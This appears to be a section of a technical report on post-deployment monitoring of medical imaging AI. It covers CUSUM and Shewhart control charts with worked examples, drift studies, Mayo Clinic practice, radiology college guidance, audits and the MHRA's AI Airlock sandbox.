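If a test needs 4,000 new images, the AI in either department will have processed 4,000 images under the changed conditions before staff learn of the drift. The larger department reaches that number in a tenth of the time, but it has not protected more patients by then.

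## Setting alert thresholds with control charts

A hospital that ran a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day would get about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) if nothing had changed. With ten independent signals, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, every time the system ran. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, can account for the ten signals but not for the daily repetition, because a system that runs indefinitely has no fixed number of tests.

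Control charts, which come from factory quality control, set alert thresholds using the average time between false alarms instead of the error rate of a single test. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) explains how hospitals could use them for AI. The charts are meant to separate common-cause variation, the ordinary ups and downs of a stable system, from special-cause variation, an unexpected change that someone should investigate.

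### From daily limits to cumulative sums

The simplest type, the Shewhart chart, plots one value a day, such as the share of X-rays that an AI flags. It raises an alarm when the value is more than three standard deviations from the reference mean. If the daily values follow a normal curve, this happens by chance on 0.27% of days. The average number of observations before an alarm, called the average run length, is then 370, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. However, about 8% of such charts would produce a false alarm within 30 days, and half within 257.

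A Shewhart chart is slow to detect small, lasting shifts because it judges each day separately. If the true mean rises by one standard deviation, only 2.3% of days cross the limit, so an alarm takes 44 days on average. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations instead:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the day's distance from the reference mean, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that the formula subtracts each day. The sum, S_t, starts at zero and cannot fall below it. The chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold, h. To detect falls as well as rises, a two-sided chart keeps a second sum with the sign of z_t reversed.

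Suppose an AI normally flags an average of 10% of X-rays each day, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the hospital sets k = 0.5 and h = 4. On day 4, a change raises the average to about 12.5%.

| Day | Flag rate | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10% | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 13% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 12% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
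| 6 | 14% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 11% | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 13% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 12% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

No single day reached the Shewhart limit of 16%, but the CUSUM raised an alarm on the sixth day of the change.

### Choosing k and h

The value of k determines which size of shift the chart detects best. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives the standard rule of setting k to half the shift that matters. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5, so the sum tends to fall by 0.5 a day before the shift and rise by 0.5 a day after it.

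The threshold h sets how much evidence is needed to trigger an alert. The table shows average run lengths in days for two-sided charts. The CUSUM figures come from the statistical software company SAS, and the Shewhart figures follow from the normal distribution.

| Chart | No change | Shift of 0.5 SD | Shift of 1 SD | Shift of 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limits at 3 SD | 370 | 155 | 44 | 6.3 |
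| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 | 368 | 29 | 11 | 5.2 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 168 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 1, h = 2.5 | 358 | 68 | 13 | 3.3 |

Raising h from 4 to 5 at k = 0.5 nearly triples the time between false alarms but delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only two days. This trade-off makes it practical to monitor many signals at once. Ten independent charts with h = 5 would together produce a false alarm about every 46 days. Raising h to about 7.3 on each chart would restore the interval to roughly 465 days, but detection would take about 15 days instead of 10.

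If k is too large, the chart can take much longer to detect a shift. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024), a study led by FDA scientists, simulated a performance measure that fell from 0.86 to 0.83, or 0.6 standard deviations. A chart with k = 0.6 and h = 4 detected the fall after 26.5 days on average, while one with k = 1 and h = 5 took 424 days. In the second chart, the allowance k was larger than the shift, so the sum kept drifting back to zero even after the change. In return, the average time between false alarms rose from 404 days to about 171 years, far longer than any hospital needs.

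### Tests on the Emory mammograms

Prathapan and colleagues also tested CUSUM on the Emory Breast Imaging Dataset, a collection of American mammograms. An AI that had won a public competition processed examinations of 12,800 women without cancer, at 100 examinations a day. After 60 days, the researchers began filtering noise out of the images, as a clinic might after a software change. The AI's average specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations.

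With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the alarm came 3.1 days after the change on average, and the time between false alarms was 285 days. With h = 5, the delay rose to 4.1 days and the time between false alarms to 990 days. With k = 1 and h = 4, the delay was 7.1 days and the time between false alarms was 14,979 days. The last figure is a rough estimate. The 1,000 simulated runs contained about 60,000 days before the change, so it must be based on about four false alarms.

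A chart that flagged only declines would have missed the rise in specificity. The experiment could not show whether the AI had improved, because the same filter might have made cancers harder to see and the collection contained too few cancers to monitor sensitivity day by day.

In a later study, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) monitored the test negativity rate. This is the share of examinations that the AI does not flag, so it needs no labels. They found that a chart detected a drift of 1.5 standard deviations within 5 days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. With 40 cases a day, they expect almost no false alarms in 60 days. The charts also worked on data that were not normally distributed, provided that k suited small shifts.

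Because these results are in standard deviations, they depend on how many patients a site examines each day. In the 2024 experiment, the standard deviation of daily specificity was 2.5 points at 100 examinations a day. At 25 a day, it would be about 5 points, so the same change would be only 0.8 standard deviations. According to the SAS figures, a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 4 would take about 13 days to detect the change instead of 5.

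Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used the same collection to simulate a change in the patients. They trained their own AI, which had a sensitivity of 68%, and tracked its sensitivity in batches of 1,000 mammograms. After 100 batches, they raised one group's share of the mammograms by 30 percentage points. They ran separate simulations for women aged 80 or over and for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, two groups in which the AI had done worse. With h at four standard deviations, the chart detected the drop in sensitivity quickly, after a few early false alarms.

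This was an easy test because the share of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women rose suddenly from less than 1% of the collection to about 31%. Only 67 of their mammograms were positive, and the team reused these repeatedly, so a few difficult images may account for much of the drop. Kundu and colleagues call the sensitivity estimate for this group unreliable. Each batch also contained about 34 positive mammograms. A screening service the size of Grampian's would need nearly three months to find 34 cancers, so its chart would gain only about four points a year.

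### Images the AI was never meant to see

An AI for chest X-rays sometimes receives a bone X-ray or a CT image by mistake. Another FDA-led team combined control charts with out-of-distribution detection, which looks for images unlike those in the training data. The method of Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, works as follows:

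1. Train a neural network on the intended kind of image, and use it to convert each image into a list of numbers.
2. Average the lists for the training images.
3. Calculate how closely each new image's list matches that average. The measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
4. Flag an image if its similarity lies more than three standard deviations from the training mean. Separately, plot the average similarity for each day.

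The team simulated two months of data, with 100 images a day. In the first month, at most 1% were of the wrong kind. In the second month of the CT experiment, 3–5% were slices from the wrong viewing angle. The Shewhart chart of daily averages raised an alarm on day 34, but most later days stayed within its limits. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days after the change, and its signal kept growing. On chest X-rays, it detected a rise in unrelated images to 2–4% on the first day of the change.

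Children's X-rays were harder to tell apart from adults'. For individual images, the method had a sensitivity of 85.4% and a specificity of 85.1%. On a day with 96 adults and 4 children, it would flag about 3 of the children but also about 14 adults, so the individual flags would be of little use. The CUSUM of daily averages detected the extra children, but also raised false alarms beforehand. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest this is partly because older teenagers look like adults on an X-ray, though that would explain missed children better than false alarms about adults.

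The choice of network mattered more than the choice of chart. On CT, the best network detected 98.5% of the wrong views, while an autoencoder trained without labels detected 1.4%. The best network was also trained on examples of wrong views, and a hospital may not have examples of an unexpected fault.

Zamzmi and colleagues see the ability to adjust control limits to recent data as an advantage, although they derived the limits in their experiments from the training images. Limits that follow recent data could hide a slow drift, just as an adaptive reference can.

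Control charts are already in live use in radiotherapy. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen et al., 2025) describes a system that logs the AI's organ outlines and compares them with the outlines used for treatment. This needs no extra labelling, because clinicians already produce the treatment outlines. In six months, the system detected 93 outliers, 16 sudden shifts and one gradual drift. It used the Nelson rules, which add alarms for patterns such as nine consecutive points on the same side of the mean.

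Outside a simulation, nobody knows exactly when a drift began, so a threshold's measured error rate depends partly on the assumed start date. Merkow and colleagues checked their alert threshold of 10 against several possible start dates for the pandemic's effect in Massachusetts. If the drift began with the state of emergency, the threshold missed 27 daily windows and gave no false alarms. If it began 30 days later, the threshold missed no windows and gave three false alarms.

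### Adjusting for the mix of patients

An ordinary CUSUM would raise an alarm if a clinic began to see older patients with more disease, even if the AI was working normally. The charts in FAMOS avoid this by adjusting for each patient's age and sex. Luis and colleagues used a CUSUM that rises when a result fits doubled odds of a finding better than the expected odds, and falls when it fits them worse. The size of each change depends on the difference in fit.

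If a patient's expected probability of a positive result is 20%, doubling the odds raises it to 33%. A positive result then adds ln(0.333/0.2), or 0.51, to the running total, and a negative one subtracts 0.18. At an expected probability of 2%, a positive result adds 0.67 and a negative one subtracts 0.02. A positive result therefore adds more when it was less expected.

Feng and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for seasonal variation, in which a hospital predicts each value from the known causes of variation and charts only the difference between the actual and predicted values. This adjustment can hide a problem caused by a change in the patient mix, since an AI may perform worse on the groups that have become more common.

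### When the reference mean or spread is wrong

All these formulas treat the reference mean and standard deviation as known, but a hospital has to estimate them from limited data. Suppose the reference data in the flag-rate example give a mean of 10%, but the true mean is 10.5%. This error of a quarter of a standard deviation has the same effect in the formula as a real shift of that size. In the SAS table, the time between false alarms for k = 0.5 and h = 5 falls from 465 to 139 days. With 16 days of reference data, about one hospital in three would have an error at least this large in either direction. With 100 days, about one in 80 would.

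Misjudging the spread is a particular risk with a curated reference dataset, because its images may not carry dates and so can't show how much results vary from day to day. If an AI flags 10% of the set, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for batches of 100. Clinic schedules and staffing also make real days differ. If they add random variation with a standard deviation of 2 points, the total standard deviation is √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 points. A chart designed for 465 days between false alarms would then give a false alarm about every 115 days. A hospital therefore needs dated batches of routine images to set the spread, even if it takes the mean from the fixed set. A set with equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, like Moscow's, could not supply a realistic mean either.

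*Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a realistic example from a 1998 textbook in which estimating the variance made a control chart's true average run length differ from the intended one by a factor of about 100.

An average across many hospitals can hide frequent false alarms at some of them. If an unlucky reference sample gives one hospital a false alarm every 50 days and a lucky one gives another hospital a false alarm every 2,000 days, the average interval of 1,025 days looks excellent. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) makes this point about industrial charts, where estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even as the average run length increases. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) found that smaller reference samples made early false alarms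 more likely on a related chart that monitors variance.

*KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, simulated 48 monitoring runs and introduced a shift into each. With h at four standard deviations, the charts detected 41 shifts but gave 59 false alarms, all in 11 runs. With h at eight, they detected 38 shifts and gave 11 false alarms, all in three runs. Poorly estimated baselines could explain why the false alarms were concentrated in so few runs, but a sum that stays above the threshold can also raise several alarms in a row.

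The simplest remedy is more reference data. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) compared reference samples of 25, 50 and 100 batches for an industrial chart, and recommends at least 100 when false alarms must be strictly limited. Collecting 100 daily batches takes more than three months. A hospital with less data can raise h to allow for the uncertainty. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) does this by resampling the reference data many times to see how much the estimates could have varied. The hospital can then choose an h that would keep false alarms rare enough for, say, 90% of possible reference samples.

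The calculations also assume that each value is independent of the one before. The overlapping windows in CheXstray and MMC+ break this assumption, so a few unusual days would keep raising the sum for a month. A CUSUM works better with separate daily or weekly batches.

### Monitoring as hypothesis testing

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals treat monitoring as a series of formal tests with error rates stated in advance. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release, and they describe current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive.

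Dolin and colleagues propose that a hospital first test whether the data have changed. If they have, the hospital collects labels and tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance, τ. The null hypothesis is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where M₀ and M₁ are the AI's performance before and after release. A separate test checks whether performance has dropped below a fixed minimum. If performance has fallen, the hospital looks for the patients most affected. Dolin and colleagues also propose testing whether the AI's errors have moved from one kind of patient to another, which an average can hide.

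An average run length of 465 days is a false-alarm rate stated in advance, and it depends on assumptions about the data just as a t-test does. Dolin and colleagues therefore undersell control charts when they classify them as heuristics, useful tools without formal guarantees on error rates. Prathapan has presented an FDA tool, AIM-CU, that calculates a chart's settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates the resulting detection delay. The formal tests compare one earlier sample with one later sample, so running them daily again produces the 18 false alarms a year. Dolin and colleagues point to methods for controlling errors across a continuing series of tests, but their own formulas do not include them.

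The tolerance is the most useful part of the proposal, because it stops a hospital from treating every statistically significant difference as a problem. But Dolin and colleagues leave its value to the user, beyond saying it should reflect a clinically meaningful drop. The first test has no tolerance, so with enough images it will detect trivial changes. It can also miss harmful changes, because drift and accuracy are only weakly linked, and the hospital would then never run the second test.

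Even with an agreed tolerance, the second test can take years. Suppose a mammography AI had a sensitivity of 90%, the hospital set τ at 5 percentage points, and the AI then found 80 of the next 100 cancers. Measured sensitivity fell by 10 points, twice the tolerance. But if the true sensitivity were 85%, the AI would still find 80 or fewer about one time in ten, so the test would not reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall from 90% to 80%, the hospital would need about 340 cancers, which would take 27 months in Grampian.

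Throughout that time, the official result would be "no significant decline". Dolin and colleagues say that this kind of test is particularly useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but failing to prove a decline does not show that performance was sustained. To show that, the hospital would have to reverse the hypotheses, so that the test assumes performance has fallen by more than τ unless the data show otherwise. A change control plan can require an update to pass this reversed test.

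With either approach, a hospital still has to decide which change matters, and counting the patients affected can make that easier. If 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, a 5-point fall in sensitivity means one more missed cancer for every 2,500 women screened. A 3-point rise in the recall rate means 30 more recalls for every 1,000. If clinicians decide that this is the smallest rise worth investigating, and the daily standard deviation is also 3 points, the rule for k gives 0.5. With h = 5, the alarm would come after about 10 days on average. At 100 examinations a day, about 30 additional women would have been recalled by then.

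## What hospitals and radiology colleges do in practice

The Mayo Clinic uses control charts mainly to check that each of its imaging AI algorithms is running and receiving suitable images. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff monitor 17 algorithms that the clinic developed in-house and has released since 2019. Twelve of them outline or measure anatomy, such as the kidneys or the aorta, and the other five process images, for example by removing noise.

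Together the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. One that measures body composition on CT scans accounts for 78% of the runs, while three others each run only three or four times a week. Systematic monitoring began in the spring of 2024. Before then, radiologists were often the first to notice a fault, when a result they were waiting for didn't arrive.

### What Mayo measures and how often

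The clinic counts runs and technical failures for every algorithm, but it has less information on whether the results were correct or whether anyone used them.

| Measure | Algorithms covered | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Runs and technical failures | All 17 | Includes runs whose results nobody used |
| Radiologists' decisions to accept, rework or reject a result | 4 | Radiologists can use a result without recording a decision |
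| Orders for the algorithm | 2 | The choice of scan protocol starts the algorithm, whether or not anyone ordered it |
| Mentions in radiology reports | Those whose results normally appear in reports | Radiologists edit the templates, and often use a denoised image without mentioning it |
| Outlines that staff have corrected | 3 | Staff start from the AI's outline, which may influence the correction |

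Specialists check and correct the outlines produced by four algorithms before anyone uses them for 3D models. Radiologists review the results of another four in a viewer that records their decisions. Staff also look at the output of the remaining nine, but no system formally records their opinions.

A program emails IT staff daily about technical failures and high memory use, and anyone who sees a wrong result can file a ticket. Every week, the monitoring team reviews run counts, failures and data drift on dashboards. Hospital leaders and the clinicians who proposed an algorithm can also see these dashboards. Once a year, each algorithm gets a full review, which includes feedback from users and a search for scan settings associated with failures.

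The team sets control limits for scan settings and patient demographics from the data it used to develop each algorithm, and limits for run counts from earlier calendar years. A scan triggers an alert if it comes from an unfamiliar scanner model or has a setting outside the range seen before. A range check can miss a large change within the range. For example, if the development scans had slices between 0.5 and 5 mm thick, the hospital could switch from mostly 5 mm to mostly 1 mm without an alert. The team therefore also compares whole distributions, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and similar measures.

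The development data thus serve as a reference dataset, although the team may widen the limits once an algorithm has worked well with new settings. Cook and colleagues do not describe repeat tests on stored scans.

### What the monitoring found

The run counts of two algorithms fell to zero. The first maps nerve fibres in the brain on MRI scans. Someone had changed the text description attached to the scans, so the routing software no longer recognised them. Support staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team corrected the routing rules. The second algorithm, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped receiving scans after a change to the hospital's computer systems. The team retired it because a replacement was already in use elsewhere in the clinic.

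The nerve-fibre algorithm normally runs 29 times a week, so a week without a run is very unlikely to be chance. An algorithm that averages three runs a week will have an empty week by chance about 5% of the time (e⁻³). Two empty weeks in a row happen by chance about 0.25% of the time, close to the false-alarm rate of a Shewhart chart, so staff might reasonably wait for the second before acting.

Another chart showed an unexpected peak in decisions about body composition results. A new user who wanted the results of a kidney stone algorithm was accepting or rejecting the body composition results by mistake, which could have put unwanted measurements into patients' records. The team clarified its training material.

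The fourth problem took the longest to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed on scans from photon-counting CT scanners, a new type that can produce larger images and thinner slices. Specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 to 44 minutes. Some runs took more than an hour to fail. At 159 runs a week, a 5% failure rate would mean about eight failures and more than three hours of extra turnaround time.

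Specialists had reported many of these failures, but each ticket seemed to describe a different problem. The team found the pattern only in the 2024 annual review. The monthly failure rate had risen through much of that year while its running average stayed below 5%. An average can hide such a rise, since eleven months at 2% and one at 20% average only 3.5%. The team now excludes images larger than 512 × 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and has begun developing a new model for the new scanners.

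All four problems involved missing results, failed runs or misuse. None was a loss of accuracy in the results the AI delivered, but this is weak evidence that accuracy was stable, because the clinic does not routinely measure the accuracy of most of the algorithms.

Cook and colleagues do not report staff hours or costs, but their paper has 24 authors from radiology, IT and digital health, which suggests that few hospitals could copy the whole system. Mayo also has the development data and can change its own models, while a hospital that buys AI usually lacks that data and cannot change the model.

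### How 16 radiologists monitor AI

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States between April and June 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI, in many cases because their projects were still in early validation.

The sample cannot give a reliable national figure. Chow and colleagues invited 36 radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, and the interviewer, who worked for a radiology AI company, already knew nine of those who took part. But the result is consistent with a larger 2022 survey they cite, where 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's.

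The most common method was to compare the AI's results on past cases with the radiologists' reports by hand. Only one participant, in the United States, described using a language-processing program to extract diagnoses from reports. Others saved interesting errors in a shared folder or reported them through a form. Statistical monitoring was rare, although four participants thought methods that don't need ground truth could be a useful supplement.

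The main obstacle was time, and one radiologist had done the work unpaid. Another said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to give feedback. Privacy rules also made it hard to share data with vendors.

Several participants distrusted systems that ask radiologists to click "agree" or "disagree", because people click only when they feel like it, and more often when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 images, and radiologists click on half of the errors but only a tenth of the correct results. They record 25 disagreements and 95 agreements, so the agreement rate is 79%, the same as in Moscow, although the AI is right 95% of the time. If they start clicking on a fifth of the correct results, the rate rises to 88% even though the AI hasn't changed.

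Only one participant, a radiologist working in the UK, proposed anything like a fixed reference dataset. The radiologist suggested that regional imaging networks could help create ground-truth datasets for regular testing. Departments in a network could share the cost of expert labels, which few could afford alone.

### What the radiology societies ask of hospitals

In January 2024, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand jointly published *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen et al., 2024). It advises hospitals to test an AI on local data before adopting it, or at least to compare their scanners, protocols and patients with those in the manufacturer's tests. A hospital can also record the characteristics of the AI's inputs at acceptance and watch for changes. A relevant change would trigger a new test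 of the AI's performance.

The statement recommends a yearly check but describes it inconsistently. In one passage, hospitals should re-evaluate the performance of every AI at least once a year, while in another they need only decide each year whether performance needs assessing. The difference matters to a hospital with many products, because each re-evaluation requires a new set of local cases.

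In their advice to regulators, Brady and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer's quality plan could include routinely running the AI on a constant set of cases, including difficult or borderline ones. They present this as a safeguard against both software upgrades and changes in patients, but unchanged cases can reveal only the effects of upgrades. They also seem to misreport the Scottish mammography case, blaming an AI update when the mammography machines' software had changed instead.

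### Audits in the United Kingdom

In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026) relies mainly on audits of live cases. It first asks departments to list their AI products. Since October 2024, UK law has required such a list for software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year it was installed. The year alone is too imprecise to link a sudden change in results to an update, so departments should record the exact date.

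The college wants departments to audit the AI's results regularly, ideally against pathology or the patient's eventual outcome, but otherwise against follow-up scans or the radiologist's report. Its worked example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays:

1. Run the AI in shadow mode, in which clinicians cannot see its results.
2. Compare the results with the radiologists' reports, and have an expert examine the disagreements.
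3. Repeat the audit once clinicians can see the AI's results, and again at intervals.
4. Investigate if disagreement rises. In the college's illustration, an increase from 3% to 8% over two audits leads to a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring until staff understand the cause.

The college leaves sample sizes and alert thresholds to each department. With 100 cases in each audit, a difference as large as that between 3% and 8% would occur by chance more than one time in ten. A department would need about 330 cases per audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 8% at the usual 5% significance level.

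The shadow-mode result is also a poor baseline for live use. Radiologists who can see the AI's answer may agree with it more often, so disagreement could fall when the AI goes live, which could hide a decline in its accuracy. The first live audit is a better baseline for later ones.

The guidance describes one test that used the same scans twice, an internal audit comparing the old and new versions of lung nodule measurement software after an update. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in size was large enough to change the follow-up. The guidance does not report how many scans the audit covered or which version was more accurate. It recommends comparing results before and after any upgrade, but does not recommend keeping a fixed set of scans to do so.

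### The American registry and accreditation programme

The American College of Radiology (ACR) relies on its registry, Assess-AI, which compares hospitals by how often their AI agrees with radiologists' reports. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* list comparisons with national figures and with similar hospitals, such as those in the same region or of the same type. Fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, plus $500 for hospitals new to ACR's registries. The registry covers about a dozen AI uses, including detecting bleeding in the skull and pneumothorax and assessing bone age (ACR, 2026).

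Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms* compares the need to check AI regularly with the need to calibrate a CT scanner. Physicists can check a scanner with the same phantom each time, but the registry has no equivalent.

At its 2026 annual meeting, the ACR also approved recommendations for practices that use imaging AI. It asks them to test each product on local images from various scanners and protocols, with targets agreed beforehand, and then to continuously monitor accuracy, drift and results for patient subgroups. The recommendations do not require a fixed test set.

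They are the basis for an accreditation programme that the college announced on 1 December 2026. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that it will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027. The programme will assess acceptance testing, continuous monitoring, governance, security and staff training. A simpler recognition scheme from 2024 had attracted 22 health systems with 965 facilities, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*.

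| Source | Baseline | Acceptance test | Repeat test on fixed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic (practice) | Development data for scan settings; earlier years for run counts | Limited release to volunteer radiologists | None described |
| Five societies, 2024 | Input characteristics recorded at acceptance | Local data, where feasible | Suggested for manufacturers' quality plans |
| Royal College of Radiologists, 2026 | Earlier audits | Shadow mode, in the worked example | Not required; one example compares two versions on the same scans |
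| American College of Radiology, 2026 | National figures and similar hospitals | Varied local images and targets set in advance | Not required |

### Why agreement with the radiologist is not the same as accuracy

Audits and registries both rely on the radiologist's report because it is usually the only reference answer available for every image. Neither can detect errors that the AI and the radiologist both make.

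Suppose that 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a pneumothorax. The AI and the radiologist both find 40 of them, the radiologist alone finds 5, the AI alone finds 2, and both miss 3. Measured against the radiologist's reports, the AI's sensitivity is 40/45, or 89%. An expert review of the disagreements adds the AI's 2 extra cases, so its sensitivity becomes 42/47, which is still 89%. The true figure is 42/50, or 84%, but nobody reviews the 3 cases that both missed, because the AI and the report agree on them.

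The Royal College argues that an audit meant only to detect change may not need a full expert review, provided the method stays the same. This is reasonable if the reports' errors also stay the same, but they may change if new radiologists join the department or existing ones begin to rely on the AI. Brady and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which even the most experienced readers did significantly worse when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. To limit this effect, a department could have radiologists read a small random sample each month without seeing the AI's results.

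Automated reading of the reports adds another source of error. The ACR registry uses language models to extract findings, and calls the result "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. When a condition is uncommon, even rare mistakes can distort the measured performance of an imaging AI. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 head CTs show bleeding, and that the AI and the radiologists get every scan right. If the language model misreads one of the 50 positive reports and 19 of the 950 negative ones, it labels 68 scans as positive. The AI flagged 49 of these, so its sensitivity appears to be 72% instead of 100%.

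*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used language models to read the reports of 29,766 head CTs and check a commercial AI that detects bleeding in the skull. The two best models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, achieved an AUC of only 0.78. Newer models probably read reports better, but switching to one could change every hospital's agreement rate on the same day. Before switching, the registry could test the new model on a fixed set of reports labelled by experts.

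For some products, the comparison is hardly possible. Brady and colleagues point out that people cannot easily reproduce many measurements on a large scale, and that only a patient's later history can confirm a risk score.

### When AI reports normal X-rays alone

Some developers want AI to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. One company, Oxipit, already has European certification for this. In the UK it is illegal, because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign the report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*). If the law changed, hospitals could no longer audit disagreements between the AI and radiologists on these X-rays, because radiologists would not report them. Nash and colleagues also doubt that hospitals could rely on incident reports, since staff report few problems with medical devices.

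They propose that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. Brady and colleagues also suggest checking random samples of autonomous AI results against ground truth. The number of X-rays needed depends on how rarely the AI misses something. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which AI set up for this task had a sensitivity above 99% and a specificity between 28% and 67%.

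Suppose a hospital network takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 30,000 are abnormal, and its AI has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%. The AI would report 35,300 X-rays as normal, 300 of them wrongly, an error rate of 0.85%. If its sensitivity fell to 98%, misses would double to 600 and the error rate would rise to 1.7%. Radiologists would have to read about 1,200 randomly chosen X-rays to have about an 80% chance of detecting this rise.

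If radiologists read one in 30 of the X-rays the AI called normal, collecting that sample would take about a year, and the AI would miss 300 more abnormal X-rays in the meantime. If they read one in ten, it would take about four months, and the AI would miss 100 instead of 300. Reading one in ten would still spare them about 32,000 X-rays a year.

Radiologists may look less carefully at an X-ray if they know the AI has called it normal, so the sampled X-rays should be mixed into their ordinary work without being marked. This would also address Nash and colleagues' concern that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what a normal one looks like.

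## The UK regulator's sandbox and the reference dataset that ages

A fixed reference dataset gradually stops resembling the patients and scanners an AI is used with. On 11 February 2026, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop where regulators, clinicians, developers and academics discussed this and other problems of managing AI after its release. The workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which the MHRA and developers examine how medical device rules apply to real products.

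The pilot phase ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with four products, including FAMOS, the monitoring service installed in Leeds and Glasgow. For the second phase, which ended in spring 2026, the MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes three kinds of test: a workshop, an experiment in a controlled data environment, and a trial in the intended setting that uses stored or synthetic data and doesn't affect patients. Eye2Gene, which reads retinal scans, and DeepX, which assesses skin lesions, took part only in the workshop, so the Airlock produced expert opinion about them rather than measurements.

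The opinions in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* are those of the delegates, and the document opens with a notice that it is not an MHRA policy position. The PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, led the drafting. The reports on each phase are not formal guidance either, according to MHRA's web page *AI Airlock*.

### Why a benchmark for Eye2Gene goes out of date

Inherited retinal diseases affect about 1 in 3,000 people. Most new treatments work only for patients with a particular faulty gene, so patients need to know which gene causes their disease. Eye2Gene, which is still a research tool, ranks the likely genes from a patient's scans. Its developers count a result as correct if the right gene is among the top five.

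The tool already covers more genes than first planned. *Can artificial intelligence accelerate the diagnosis of inherited retinal diseases?* (Nguyen, Woof and colleagues, 2023) described a plan to cover 36 genes, using scans from one make of scanner, the Heidelberg Spectralis. The version tested in *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene* (Pontikos, Woof and colleagues, 2025) covers 63 of the more than 270 genes known to cause these diseases. A benchmark built for 36 genes could not measure how well the tool recognises the other 27.

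The mix of patients matters as much as the list of genes. Eye2Gene was right for 90.1% of patients in Oxford but only 70.4% in Tokyo. Pontikos and colleagues used its accuracy for each gene at Moorfields, the London eye hospital that supplied the training data, to predict its overall accuracy at each hospital from that hospital's mix of genes. The predictions were 89.6% for Oxford and 71.0% for Tokyo, so the mix of genes accounts for nearly all of the gap.

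Suppose a developer tests such a tool on patients like Oxford's, but half of its later users have a mix of genes like Tokyo's. Its accuracy in use would be about 80%, but the benchmark would still give 90%. Switching to a benchmark like Tokyo's would lower the score by 20 points with no change to the software. If the change control plan required 85%, the software would pass on the first benchmark and fail on the second.

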